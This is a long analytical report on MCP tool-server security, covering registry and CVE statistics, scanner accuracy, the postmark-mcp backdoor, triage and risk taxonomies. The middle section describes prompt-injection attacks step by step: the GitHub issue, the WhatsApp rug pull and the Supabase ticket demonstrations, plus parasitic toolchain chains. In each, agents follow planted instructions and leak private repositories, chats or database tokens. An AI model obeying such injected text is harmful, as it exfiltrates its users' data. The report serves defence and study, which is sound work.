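*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. The median server had one GitHub star, a kind of bookmark, so few outsiders are likely to have read its code. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) classed more than half of 8,401 projects from six marketplaces as low-value or abandoned.

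The NSA notes that MCP's documentation lists many popular servers as no longer maintained, including some that handle files and databases. When a maintainer archives a project, updates stop but installed copies keep running, so operators have to find a maintained replacement or take over the code.

Organisations often do not know which tool servers they have. An accountant, for example, can add one to her AI assistant without an administrator's help. Her firm can search managed laptops for the assistants' configuration files and look for MCP headers in traffic that its gateway can read. If the firm's identity provider controls access to remote servers, it also has a list of those servers. All three methods miss a server on a private laptop.

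An inventory entry should contain what the firm needs when someone announces a flaw:

```json
{
  "server": "invoice-helper",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "installed_on": ["laptop-accounts-04"],
  "responsible": "finance-it",
  "can_reach": ["invoice database (read)", "internet"],
  "credentials": ["INVOICE_DB_KEY"],
  "maintained": true
}
```

The firm can use a server's version to tell whether a flaw affects it. The lists of destinations and credentials show what an attacker could gain. The NSA suggests enrolling servers in an internal registry and having staff get them from there. Approval has to be quick, or employees will keep installing servers themselves.

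Customers of a hosted server usually have no version number to compare with a CVE record. The operator can fix a flaw for every customer at once, but can also introduce a new one just as quickly without anyone noticing. Customers can ask for a contract that requires notice of changes to the server, and can regularly repeat a few tests, such as checking that it still rejects a token meant for another service.

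### Counting CVE records

He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the CVE database for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" and found 119 records from January 2025 to February 2026. Most were unrelated, because MCP is also an abbreviation in chip packaging and Linux drivers. Removing these, along with duplicates and incomplete records, left 24. The researchers rated 14 critical and 7 high, and traced 18 of the 24 to programs that did not check their input properly.

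Shi and colleagues ran nearly the same search in the US National Vulnerability Database, also in February 2026. They kept 35 of the 116 results, all flaws in open-source MCP servers. Of the 24 flaws that He and colleagues kept, only 11 were in servers, and the rest were in clients and development kits. The two server counts differ by a factor of about three because the teams made different judgments about which records were relevant and complete enough. CloudSEK, a security vendor, reports more than 30 CVEs for January and February 2026 alone.

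A CVE count also misses flaws that have no CVE number. Shi and colleagues found 18 of their 53 flaws in GitHub discussions rather than in the database. The dates in the smaller dataset do not show a trend either, because the sources for 14 of its 24 records gave only the year, and those records were dated January 2025 by default.

### Studies of server code

In June 2025, Hasan, Li and colleagues published the first large study of server code, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*. They examined 1,899 open-source servers, 343 from the official collection and 1,556 found on GitHub. Using SonarQube, a general code checker, they found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers. Exposed credentials were the most common, at 3.6%. A second scanner, built for MCP, reported poisoned tool descriptions in 5.5%.

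Kraishan's study of September 2026 was several times larger, covering the source code of 14,353 servers from the official registry. The scanner used 31 text patterns to look for eight kinds of weakness and flagged seven of them. To measure how often it was wrong, Kraishan checked 42 flagged results by hand for each of the seven. For command injection, 7 of the 42 were real. The scanner had flagged 1.06% of servers for this weakness, so the corrected share is 1.06% × 7/42, or about 0.18%.

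| Weakness | Servers flagged | Flags that were real | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without proper checks | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Dependencies without a fixed version | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Unchecked outgoing requests | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Token passthrough | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |

Pattern scanners work well for weaknesses visible in a single line of code, such as a missing version number. Command injection depends on where a value comes from and how the program uses it later, which a pattern can't follow.

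The corrected shares may still be too low. Kraishan also read 120 files that the scanner had passed and found real problems in two, both token passthrough. If those files were typical, the scanner missed problems in more than 4,000 of the 248,817 files it scanned, nearly as many as its 4,719 findings. The sample is too small to be sure, but it makes the 0.54% figure for token passthrough doubtful.

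Command injection was rare in this census but made up 27 of the 53 flaws that Shi and colleagues collected. The scanner probably missed some cases. Researchers also look for flaws that let them run commands, and have more reason to report them than a missing login on a stranger's test server. CVE records are therefore a poor guide to which weaknesses are most common.

### What scanners disagree about

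Estimates of how common tool poisoning is differ even more. Hasan and colleagues reported it in 5.5% of servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) found 833 vulnerable servers in four registries, but only 18 with suspicious tool descriptions or other metadata. At least five of those 18 seemed careless rather than malicious. One, for example, had an email tool with an instruction for the model to use another tool afterwards. Kraishan found no poisoned descriptions in 14,353 servers, though the search patterns could have missed disguised wording. Openly worded poisoning is probably rare in public registries, and the 5.5% may include harmless text that resembles an instruction.

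Language models can scan code too, but they raise many false alarms. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent based on Google's Gemini flagged 17,558 flaws in about 19,000 servers, and a second pass kept just over 15,000. An agent based on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then checked a random sample of 2,287 of these and upheld 438, or 19%. It may have rejected some real flaws. Still, sending maintainers all 15,000 reports would bury the real flaws among false ones, so a finder should confirm a flaw before reporting it.

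Scanners that read source code cannot examine a hosted server whose code is private, and they rarely notice missing ownership checks, such as the one that would have kept Asana customers' data separate. A server's popularity does not make up for these limits. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* reports that, among 9,695 servers, those with verification badges averaged nearly as many security issues as those without.

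### Five separate fixes for the same mistake

In October 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed an SSRF flaw that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had found. In each case, an MCP server built a web request from an address or path it received, without checking where the request would go.

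The organisations did not share a faulty library. Google's toolbox followed redirects without checking their destination, and Google added lists of allowed and blocked network addresses. Weaviate limited one module to Google's own hosts. One of the two content-fetching tools in JPMorgan's server checked the domain against an allowlist, but the other fetched any address. JPMorgan introduced this flaw when it adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers.

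Google's case is the best documented of the five. Its advisory credits Mohiuddin, and OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) records the flaw in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, with a severity score of 8.0. Mohiuddin is the main source for the other four cases, and for the claim that five US federal servers still have open findings. He predicted in May that unrelated teams would make this mistake. The five cases support that prediction, but they don't show how common the mistake is, because he chose where to look.

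Estimates of how common these flaws are vary widely. CloudSEK cites a finding by the security company BlueRock that 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers were vulnerable to SSRF, while Kraishan's corrected figure for unchecked requests is 0.95%. A scanner that flags every tool accepting a web address will produce a much higher figure than one that looks for a few specific lines of code.

In June, Mohiuddin, using the surname Syed, submitted proposed guidance to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Revision 2025-11-25 of the MCP specification already prohibited token passthrough, so *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026) overstates the problem in claiming that the specification "does not define normative security requirements". Its call for common rules is better justified. If MCP's official libraries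 included a download function with built-in checks, developers would not have to write their own, and later fixes would reach every server that updates the library.

### Malicious packages and the limits of registries

The CVE process is designed for honest authors who make mistakes. In September 2025, a backdoor was discovered in the `postmark-mcp` package on npm, a public registry for JavaScript code. CloudSEK calls the package the first confirmed malicious MCP server found in actual use.

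The package is named after Postmark, a service for sending email. If the accountant's firm sent invoices through a malicious mail server, one added line of code could copy every message to a hidden recipient. Customers would still receive their invoices, and the tool would return a normal result to the model. The tool's description would stay the same, so pinning it would not detect the theft.

When the publisher is the attacker, waiting for a fix is pointless. The firm has to remove the package, replace every credential the server could read, and check its logs to see which messages the server handled.

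A registry lets clients find a package by its name. A digital signature shows which key signed the package and that nobody has altered it since. A provenance record identifies the source code and build system that produced it. A malicious publisher can supply all of these honestly, so none of them shows that the code is safe. Signatures and provenance records do help against someone who replaces a package without access to the publisher's key or build system. Kraishan reports that the MCP ecosystem still largely lacks signing, provenance records and automated malware review.

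A familiar name can also lead to different code or a different operator. The NSA describes MCP software that automatically looked up tool names in public registries, which let attackers get their own code loaded under a matching name. Kraishan found that 40.6% of the 8,900 registry servers with more than one version had changed "silently", meaning that their identifiers stayed the same. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions in the registry listing. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved their remote address to a different host matter more, even if most of the moves were routine, because an installed client gets no notice of the move and a takeover would look the same. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so it can't show whether the tools themselves changed.

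A firm that always installs the latest version of a tool server gets security fixes quickly but also any malicious release, while pinning an exact version avoids the malicious release but keeps old flaws. A reasonable compromise is to pin the version, wait a few days before adopting an ordinary release, and immediately install any release that repairs a flaw affecting the firm.

### Why some problems fit CVE numbers badly

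A CVE record usually names a product and the versions that contain the flaw. Prompt injection rarely fits this form. A supplier's note containing an injected instruction may work on one model and fail on another, or succeed once in fifty attempts on the same model. The model's developer, the host's developer and the server's author can each argue that someone else should prevent it, and no software update fixes the problem permanently. He and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection and tool poisoning separately from the software flaws in their dataset.

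A vulnerability number is appropriate when a program failed to enforce a rule it could have enforced. OSV's record of Google's flaw lists a malicious prompt as one way to trigger it, but Google could repair the missing address check whatever the model did. Experts also disagree about Mohiuddin's cases. According to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec regards the attacks as a form of prompt injection. He may be right about how the malicious text reaches the server, but SSRF is the more useful label for the person who has to repair it because it points to a check that the server can perform.

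Alerts can miss affected software when a design is disputed. OX Security's findings about stdio led to CVE numbers for individual applications, but Anthropic considered the behaviour of its own libraries expected. A firm that built a private tool with those libraries and the same weakness would receive no alert, because nobody else knows that the tool exists. It has to look for the pattern in its own code.

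### Triage of three findings

If the firm finds three known flaws through its inventory in one week, it can rank them by who can reach each flaw, what an attacker could do through the server, and whether a working fix exists.

| Finding | Exposure | Privilege | Fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRF in Google's toolbox (CVE-2026-14540) | Used by every assistant in the firm, including those that read suppliers' emails | Can reach the payroll system | A release after 1.4.0 | Update today |
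| SSRF in the Markdownify server (CVE-2025-5276) | One laptop, where the model can supply any web address | Can reach the office network | The first fix was incomplete | Turn the tool off today and look for a replacement |
| Flaw in the Apache Pinot server (CVE-2026-49257) | A test machine with no network connection | Invented data only | Not needed if the firm deletes the server | Delete it this week |

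Ranking the flaws by severity score would give a different order. Akamai reports a score of 10.0, the maximum, for the Apache Pinot flaw and 8.0 for Google's. These scores rate each flaw in general, so they cannot reflect that this firm's Pinot server is unreachable.

The firm should fix Google's toolbox first, because a supplier's email could trigger the flaw and expose payroll data. Before updating, it should check whether it uses the toolbox's HTTP component, which contains the flaw. After updating, it should set the permitted hosts itself instead of relying on the default.

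The firm can't assume that a flaw described as fixed is gone. In Markdownify, which converts web pages to plain text, the first repair blocked private network addresses. Shi and colleagues report that a user then pointed out that the check came from another project and had all the bypasses already known there. Turning the tool off takes a minute, though it is somewhat inconvenient for the accountant.

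The Pinot server can wait only while it stays isolated. If a colleague connects the test machine to the office network to try the server with real invoices, the server moves to the top of the list.

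## How do weaknesses of different classes combine in one incident?

Security teams triage flaws one at a time, but an attack can combine several weaknesses that would each rank low or have no CVE number. In 2025, security researchers demonstrated three such attacks in test set-ups, and none involved a real theft.

### A public issue that opens private repositories

GitHub stores programmers' code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker only filed an issue. The security company's researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They connected the account to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server.

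| What happened | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The attacker filed an issue containing instructions for AI agents | None, since GitHub deliberately lets strangers file issues |
| The user asked the agent to look at the open issues, and the model followed the instructions | Prompt injection |
| The agent read the private repositories | Authorisation, because its access covered all the user's repositories |
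| The agent copied what it found into a pull request, a proposed code change, in the public repository | Authorisation again, because the same access allowed public writing |

The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks users to approve each call by default, but Invariant Labs argues that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

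A model that ignored the issue's instructions would have stopped the attack earliest, but no model reliably ignores such instructions. The earliest dependable control would have been a credential limited to the public repository, which would have worked even if the model obeyed. The researchers also suggest a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the attack, but it would also block a developer who needs two of her own repositories for one task. It wouldn't protect private data from another server, such as one that reads local files.

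Invariant Labs says it received no reply from GitHub and that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. The NSA mentions "malicious or compromised tools" in its account of the case, but every tool in the original demonstration was genuine.

### A malicious server that never receives a call

An earlier demonstration, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), used a malicious server to steal messages through an honest one.

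1. The user connects an agent to `whatsapp-mcp`, which can read and send WhatsApp messages, and to the attacker's server, which offers a harmless "fact of the day" tool. The user approves both.
2. The next time the attacker's server starts, it supplies a different description for its tool. The host loads it without asking again, which makes this a rug pull.
3. The new description contains an instruction to send all WhatsApp messages through another phone number and attach earlier chats. The model follows it, which is prompt injection, although it never calls the fact tool.
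4. The user asks the agent to send a message. The host shows an approval dialog, but the message looks like a short greeting because the stolen chats are off-screen to the right. The user approves it without knowing what it contains.
5. The honest server sends the message to the attacker. It accepts any recipient and any content, which is a weakness in authorisation.

Pinning the description would have stopped the attack at the second step, before the new text reached the model. Sandboxing the attacker's server would not have stopped it, because that server only supplied text and the data left through WhatsApp.

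Invariant Labs then repeated the attack without a malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent read it when it listed recent chats. The researchers had to make the text look like part of the tool's output and found this version slightly harder to carry out, but it still leaked the user's contacts. Pinning doesn't help here. The earliest dependable control would be a rule in the host or server that lets the agent message only recipients the user has chosen.

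Invariant Labs reports no change by the developers of `whatsapp-mcp` or the hosts. Claude Desktop and Cursor were still vulnerable to rug pulls when Yang and colleagues later tested them.

### A support ticket that reads the database

In the third demonstration, one server provided everything the attacker needed. Researchers at General Analysis did the work, which the software developer Willison (2025) summarises in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

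In one scenario, a company keeps its customers' support tickets in a Supabase database, where row-level security rules limit which rows each customer can read. An attacker files a ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. Later, a developer asks the agent in Cursor to list the latest tickets. Cursor connects to the database through the `service_role` account, which bypasses the row-level rules. The agent reads the ticket and follows the instructions, copying a table of secret tokens into the ticket, where the attacker can read it.

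The ticket contains a prompt injection, and using such a powerful account is an authorisation failure. The agent is also a confused deputy, because it uses the developer's access for a customer who has none. Write access is another authorisation weakness, because listing tickets doesn't require it.

The earliest control is the choice of database, because a test database with invented customers has nothing to steal. If the agent must use real data, an account that can only read the tickets table would stop the attack when the agent tried to read the tokens.

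In September 2025, Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. The company also denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, but acknowledged that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. Both statements are accurate, but the row-level security rules gave no protection because they did not cover the server's account.

Supabase lets users make the agent read-only, limit it to one project, and restrict which tools the model can use. Read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing to the ticket, but the tokens could still have reached the model, and another server's tool could have sent them out. Supabase also wrapped query results in warnings to the model and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and now advises against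 connecting agents to production data at all. Supabase says many of its users build directly on their production database, so the advice may not reach those who need it most.

### Attacks without a faulty server

The honest servers in these demonstrations all worked as their developers intended. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* likewise notes that the attack did not exploit a bug in GitHub's server.

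Before version 0.2.1, a component of one WhatsApp MCP server accepted requests on the user's machine without authentication, which could let an attacker send messages and steal files, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026). Installing the update fixes this ordinary flaw, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using another server's description to instruct the model where to send messages.

The attacker needs every step to succeed. Suppose a model follows an injected instruction in 3% of attempts and the user approves the resulting call 90% of the time. The attack then succeeds in 0.03 × 0.9 = 2.7% of attempts. Better training lowers the 3%, but the attacker can try again. If the agent's credential doesn't give access to the private data, the attack fails however often the attacker tries.

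### What each additional server adds

Yosef, in *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, estimated how risk grows with the number of servers. He works for Pynt, a company that sells security for software interfaces. He took 281 popular MCP set-ups from public documentation and open-source agent frameworks and checked each for two properties:

- **Untrusted input**, such as web pages, emails or Slack messages, which 13% processed.
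- **A powerful action**, such as running code, writing files or calling a privileged interface, which 72% offered.

About 9% had both, and Yosef classed these as high-risk. Pynt reports that the risk rises to 36% with two servers, 52% with three and 92% with ten. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, gives 71% for five servers and notes that Yosef did not disclose his formula.

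The simplest estimate uses the same formula as for repeated injection attempts. If each server is exploitable with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* is exploitable is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 9% and three servers, this gives 1 − 0.91³ = 24.6%.

This leaves out pairs of servers that are only dangerous together, such as a web scraper and a server that runs commands. With those pairs included, the probability that a set-up has both untrusted input and a powerful action somewhere among its servers is 1 − 0.87^*n* − 0.28^*n* + 0.24^*n*. The subtracted terms are the probabilities of having no untrusted input and of having no powerful action. The last term adds back the set-ups with neither, which are subtracted twice.

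| Servers | One server has both properties | Both properties anywhere in the set-up | Pynt's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | 38% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 61% | 75% | 92% |

Both formulas assume independence, and the actual risk can be lower or higher if that assumption is wrong. If careful firms vet every server and careless firms vet none, the exploitable servers cluster in the careless firms, so fewer firms have at least one. In the extreme case, the risk stays at 9% however many servers each firm adds. If firms avoid duplicates, the risk is higher than the formula predicts. A firm that already has a server that reads email and runs code has little need for a second, so the exploitable servers spread across more firms. The probability that a firm has at least one can then reach *n* × *p*, which is 18% for two servers and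 90% for ten.

Dependence alone can't explain Pynt's figures. An exploitable set-up needs at least one server with untrusted input. At 13% per server, at most 26% of two-server set-ups and 39% of three-server set-ups can have one, but Pynt's figures are 36% and 52%. Either the combined set-ups contain a higher share of risky servers than the sample of 281, or Pynt used a broader definition of risk. The figures for three, five and ten servers match the simple formula if *p* is 22%, but Pynt doesn't explain why the rate would be more than double its 9%.

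VentureBeat misreported the last figure as a "92% probability of exploitation". Pynt estimated how many set-ups an attacker could exploit, not the chance that someone attacks one and its model obeys. Pynt did confirm that some combinations work. In one, a scraper fetched a web page written by an attacker, and a second server ran the page's content as a command.

The direction of Pynt's result is well supported, since adding a server can't remove a dangerous combination that already exists. Its percentages are too poorly documented to use in a risk assessment.

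### Parasitic toolchains

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) documented their method much more fully in *Parasites in the Toolchain*. They studied "parasitic toolchain attacks", in which outside text makes an agent combine legitimate tools to steal data. They examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers from three public directories, looking for tools that bring in outside text, read private data or send data out.

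A language model classified the tools from their descriptions and schemas, and three reviewers checked the results, which left 5,666 suspected tools. The team ran these in Cursor and confirmed that 1,062 tools (8.7%), on 370 servers (27.2%), had at least one of the three capabilities. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that the team could not easily get, so the true shares may be higher.

Only two servers, about 0.15% of the sample, had all three capabilities. The published shares imply about a 21% chance that ten servers picked at random would have all three between them. The chance is probably higher for real firms, because they don't choose at random and an office assistant usually needs email, files and web access.

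The researchers built ten attack chains from popular tools, nine of them across several servers, and ran each ten times with automatic approval. They emphasise that nine chains worked at least once. Of the 100 runs, 36 succeeded. The chain that never worked combined tools for scraping web pages, reading work plans and naming music collections, which the model had no natural reason to use together.

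They also tried one attack chain on several models in five host applications, using three fixed wordings. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted the attack in all 75 runs. It succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75 runs and against DeepSeek-R1 in 45 of 60. The team concludes that the attack's success depends mainly on the model, but the host mattered too. GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in 1 of 15 in Cursor.

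The two perfect scores are encouraging, but the researchers didn't adapt their wording when a model resisted. Newer models have still failed some tests in which the attacker's goal was close to the user's task. Automatic approval made these attacks easier. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage data in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users approved everything automatically.

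### Testing the whole set-up

A firm that tests each server separately would have approved almost every server in that study. It needs to test the combination that each assistant uses. The first check is simple if the firm's inventory lists each server's capabilities:

```python
DANGEROUS = {"outside_text", "private_data", "sends_out"}

def needs_review(servers):
    found = set()
    for server in servers:
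        found |= server["capabilities"]
    return DANGEROUS <= found
```

The function combines the capabilities of all the servers and checks whether they include all three dangerous ones. The accountant's invoice server has two, access to private data and exposure to outside text in suppliers' notes, so it passes on its own. A remote currency converter has only the third, the ability to send data out, because its operator receives the arguments of every call. It also passes on its own. If the accountant connects both to one assistant, the function flags the set-up. The check must also cover the host's own tools, such as a built-in web search or file reader.

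Most useful assistants will fail this check, so the firm can't simply ban every set-up that gets flagged. It can divide the servers between two assistants, limit what the invoice server may read, or require approval for calls that send data out. It should repeat the check whenever someone adds a server.

The firm can then test the set-up by putting a harmless instruction in a test invoice and a made-up secret in a test record, and checking whether the secret appears in an outgoing call. If an attack works one time in ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

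Invariant Labs says the server in the WhatsApp demonstration could activate only during a short period or for a particular group of users, so even 29 clean runs wouldn't catch a server like it. The host also needs rules that apply to every call, such as blocking messages to new recipients once the agent has read both private data and outside text.

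## How do the published taxonomies divide the risks?

Pinning tool descriptions would have stopped the rug pull in the WhatsApp demonstration, but published taxonomies differ in how they classify this kind of attack. They place rug pulls under tool injection, supply chain, approval workflows or network isolation. The classification matters because firms use these taxonomies to decide what to check and who should check it.

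### Lists that raise awareness

The seven-class scheme comes from an article by Red Hat, which sells Linux and other software to businesses. The article introduces the dangers of MCP to people about to adopt it. Its eight headings are authentication and authorisation, supply chain risks, unauthorised command execution, prompt injection, tool injection, sampling, logging, and vulnerability management.

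The seven classes split the heading on authentication and authorisation in two. They drop supply chain risks and tool injection, Red Hat's name for servers that change their tools after installation or give them deceptive names. Without those categories, a changed tool description still fits under prompt injection, but a malicious package fits badly under vulnerability management because no fix will be released for it.

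Red Hat gives a few controls under each heading and does not explain how it chose or ordered them. That is enough for an introduction, but the article is a poor guide for reviewing code. Its example of command injection is a function that starts `notify-send` from a list of arguments without a shell, which is the usual way to prevent command injection.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its list of the ten most serious risks in web applications, is preparing a similar list for MCP:

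1. Token mismanagement and secret exposure
2. Privilege escalation via scope creep
3. Tool poisoning
4. Software supply chain attacks and dependency tampering
5. Command injection and execution
6. Prompt injection via contextual payloads
7. Insufficient authentication and authorisation
8. Lack of audit and telemetry
9. Shadow MCP servers, which staff run without approval
10. Context injection and over-sharing

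The list was still in beta in late November 2026, when the project's page placed it in phase three of five, "Beta Release and Pilot Testing". Companies already measure products against it. Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10* maps the company's agent governance toolkit to version 0.1 of the list and describes the result as an internal self-assessment, not a third-party audit. To judge a claim that a product covers the list, a buyer needs to know who checked it and against which version.

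Some of OWASP's ten items overlap. Its definition of tool poisoning includes compromised tool outputs, and its definition of prompt injection includes instructions that arrive as text from any source. A tool result with a hidden instruction therefore fits both.

The NSA's guidance of May 2026 is for organisations that want to use MCP in sensitive work. Its eight headings are access control, insecure context or data serialisation, poor approval workflows, token or session security, misconfigurations and poor implementation, inconsistent behaviours, poor or missing audit logs, and denial of service. The headings mix absent safeguards (missing audit logs), attacks (denial of service) and properties of language models (inconsistent behaviours). To illustrate inconsistent behaviours, the NSA describes two travel assistants that receive the same request, where one connects it to an old email about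 a holiday and the other treats it as new.

The NSA describes real cases separately and doesn't assign them to its eight headings. Several involve prompt injection or command execution, neither of which has a heading. Patching known flaws appears only among the recommendations. These gaps matter little in guidance for administrators, but an analyst sorting incidents under the headings would soon have to guess where some belong.

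### Separating new threats from old ones

The Coalition for Secure AI's paper is a threat model, a systematic account of what could go wrong in a system and which controls apply. The coalition's governing board approved it on 8 January 2026, though its text still carries the label "Draft". It has twelve categories, from improper authentication to insufficient logging, and links each to controls. It also sorts the threats into three tiers:

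- **MCP-specific** (7 threats), which arise from the protocol's own design, such as tool poisoning and shadow servers.
- **MCP-contextualised** (8 threats), which existed before but take a different form in MCP, such as prompt injection and approval fatigue.
- **Conventional** (19 threats), such as token theft, command injection and path traversal.

The total is 34 threats, although the abstract puts it at "almost forty". The tiers help a security team divide its work, since the team probably already has controls for most of the conventional threats and can spend its time on the other 15.

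The boundary between the tiers is not entirely clear. The paper puts prompt injection, which is older than MCP, in the middle tier and defines it to include instructions hidden in resources and tool metadata. Tool poisoning and poisoned resource content both fit that definition, yet the paper counts them as MCP-specific.

The categories overlap too. In the coalition's table, nine of the 34 threats stand in more than one category:

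- poisoned resource content
- shadow MCP servers
- privilege escalation, which the table also lists as the confused deputy
- improper separation of customers
- command injection
- exposure of the file system
- insufficient integrity checks
- supply chain compromise
- unrestricted network access

Shadow (unapproved) servers appear in three categories, and because of repeats like this, the 34 threats make up 44 entries. The repetition is harmless for a reader looking for controls and may even help. It causes trouble when a firm counts its findings by category, because one shadow server could add to three totals.

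Some attacks also appear in odd categories. The paper gives rug pulls as an example of dependency and update attacks, which the table lists only under network binding and isolation failures. The appendix puts rug pulls under missing integrity controls, which fits much better.

### Grouping threats by remedy

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, offer the most detailed scheme, with 38 categories. They label each with STRIDE, a checklist for threat modelling that Kohnfelder and Garg described at Microsoft in 1999. The name is made of the initials of six kinds of harm, which for the invoice server would be:

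- **Spoofing**: someone poses as the accountant.
- **Tampering**: someone changes the account number on an invoice.
- **Repudiation**: someone deletes an invoice and can deny it because nothing recorded the deletion.
- **Information disclosure**: a competitor reads the customer list.
- **Denial of service**: a flood of requests stops the server from answering.
- **Elevation of privilege**: someone with read access gains the power to delete.

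STRIDE sorts threats into six types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst goes through a system's components and asks which of the six could happen at each. The checklist suits programs with fixed behaviour and does little to identify causes. For example, MCP-38 labels indirect prompt injection only as information disclosure, but an injected instruction to delete an invoice is tampering.

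Shen and colleagues built the scheme in four steps.

1. They went through the user's interactions, the client, the transport and messages, and the server, and asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each.
2. They compared the candidates with two OWASP lists, with MITRE ATT&CK (a catalogue of attackers' techniques) and with earlier research on MCP. They merged candidates that shared a root cause and a place of attack, and split those that needed different remedies.
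3. They kept only threats that someone had carried out, either in a laboratory or in actual use.
4. They grouped the remaining 38 into five categories by the kind of remedy each needs: semantic manipulation and poisoning; prompt injection and boundary breaking; identity, trust and supply chain; access control and logic drift; and data exfiltration and resource abuse.

The rule in step 3 should exclude purely speculative threats, but some categories have weak sources. The only primary source in the defining table for transport tampering and reconnaissance of tool lists is an OWASP list for web interfaces from 2023, the year before MCP came out. The paper also describes indirect prompt injection as "Confirmed in production" by the GitHub case, but that was a demonstration using the researchers' own accounts. The category still qualifies because a laboratory attack is enough under the rule.

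Step 4 works less well for command injection. The scheme puts it in the category on prompt injection and boundary breaking, whose stated remedy is to isolate context in the host. Isolation would not repair a server that pastes an argument into a shell command. The text lists flaws such as SSRF under identity and supply chain, but the table lists them under prompt injection.

### What the tests of MCP-38 can show

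To evaluate the taxonomy, Shen and colleagues mapped it to OWASP's 2025 list for applications built on language models and its 2026 list for agents. All ten items on each list had at least one matching category. This result was close to guaranteed, because the lists were inputs to the taxonomy in step 2. It shows that the researchers did not drop any OWASP items, but it can't show that the 38 categories are complete or well separated.

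The mapping also contradicts the paper's claim that preference manipulation (wording a tool's description so that the model favours it), rug pulls and DNS rebinding have no OWASP equivalent. The paper's own table assigns all three to OWASP items, and lists each of the 38 categories beside at least one item from the 2025 list. The mapping now needs an update because the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition of the list on 2 September.

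For the other test, the researchers checked which of the 38 categories five security products cover. They report that the products together cover at most 18, but the accompanying table contains only ten different categories. Either number suggests large gaps in the products' coverage but doesn't measure the quality of the taxonomy. The evaluation also doesn't test whether two analysts would give the same incident the same category.

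*MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) comes closer to such a test. It describes a program in which a language model reads news and vulnerability reports and labels them with the 38 categories of MCP-38. Given an article about the GitHub case, the model chose indirect prompt injection and data exfiltration, which matched the experts' labels. This is one incident, and the researchers acknowledge that they still need to measure accuracy on a larger set. The two labels also leave out excessive permissions, another MCP-38 category. Narrower permissions were the earliest dependable control in the GitHub case, so a firm that read only the labels could miss the most useful fix.

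The same program scores each threat from 0 to 10. By default it uses this formula:

score = 10 × *P* × (0.35*L* + 0.30*S* + 0.20*I* + 0.15*D*), with a maximum of 10

*L* is the severity of the impact, *S* the attack's success rate, *I* how long the effect lasts and *D* how easy the attack is, each on a scale up to 1. *P* raises the score for types of attack specific to agents. For direct prompt injection, the researchers set *L* = 6/7, *S* = 0.85, *I* = 0.75, *D* = 1 and *P* = 1.2. The terms in brackets add up to 0.855, which gives a score of 10.26, capped at 10 and rated "critical".

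TechRepublic reported a 0.05% success rate for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate (*S* = 0.0005), the terms add up to 0.60 and the score is 7.2, which is still "high". An attack that never worked would also score 7.2, because the formula adds likelihood to harm, whereas risk measures normally multiply them. Organisations can change the formula, and those that use it for ranking probably should.

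### Failures without an attacker

All the schemes so far are mainly about attackers. But the accountant's assistant could also lose the firm money without being attacked, for example by misreading a due date and paying a supplier twice. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, December 2025), a survey of the research, separates such safety failures from security threats.

One paper's security table lists eight categories: context poisoning, prompt injection, unauthorised context injection, data leakage, cross-session contamination, supply-chain attacks, protocol abuse and denial of service. According to the table, six of these occur only while the agent is running, so a check at installation would miss them. Supply-chain attacks occur at installation or update, and unauthorised context injection can occur at any of these stages.

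The safety table has four categories:

- **Epistemic integrity** covers answers and actions based on incomplete or wrongly retrieved information.
- **Adversarial resilience** covers hidden instructions in outside data.
- **Alignment consistency** covers conflicts between the policies of the host's model and those of a server.
- **Systemic governance** covers weak human oversight and unclear responsibility, for instance when three companies supply the host, the data and the tool.

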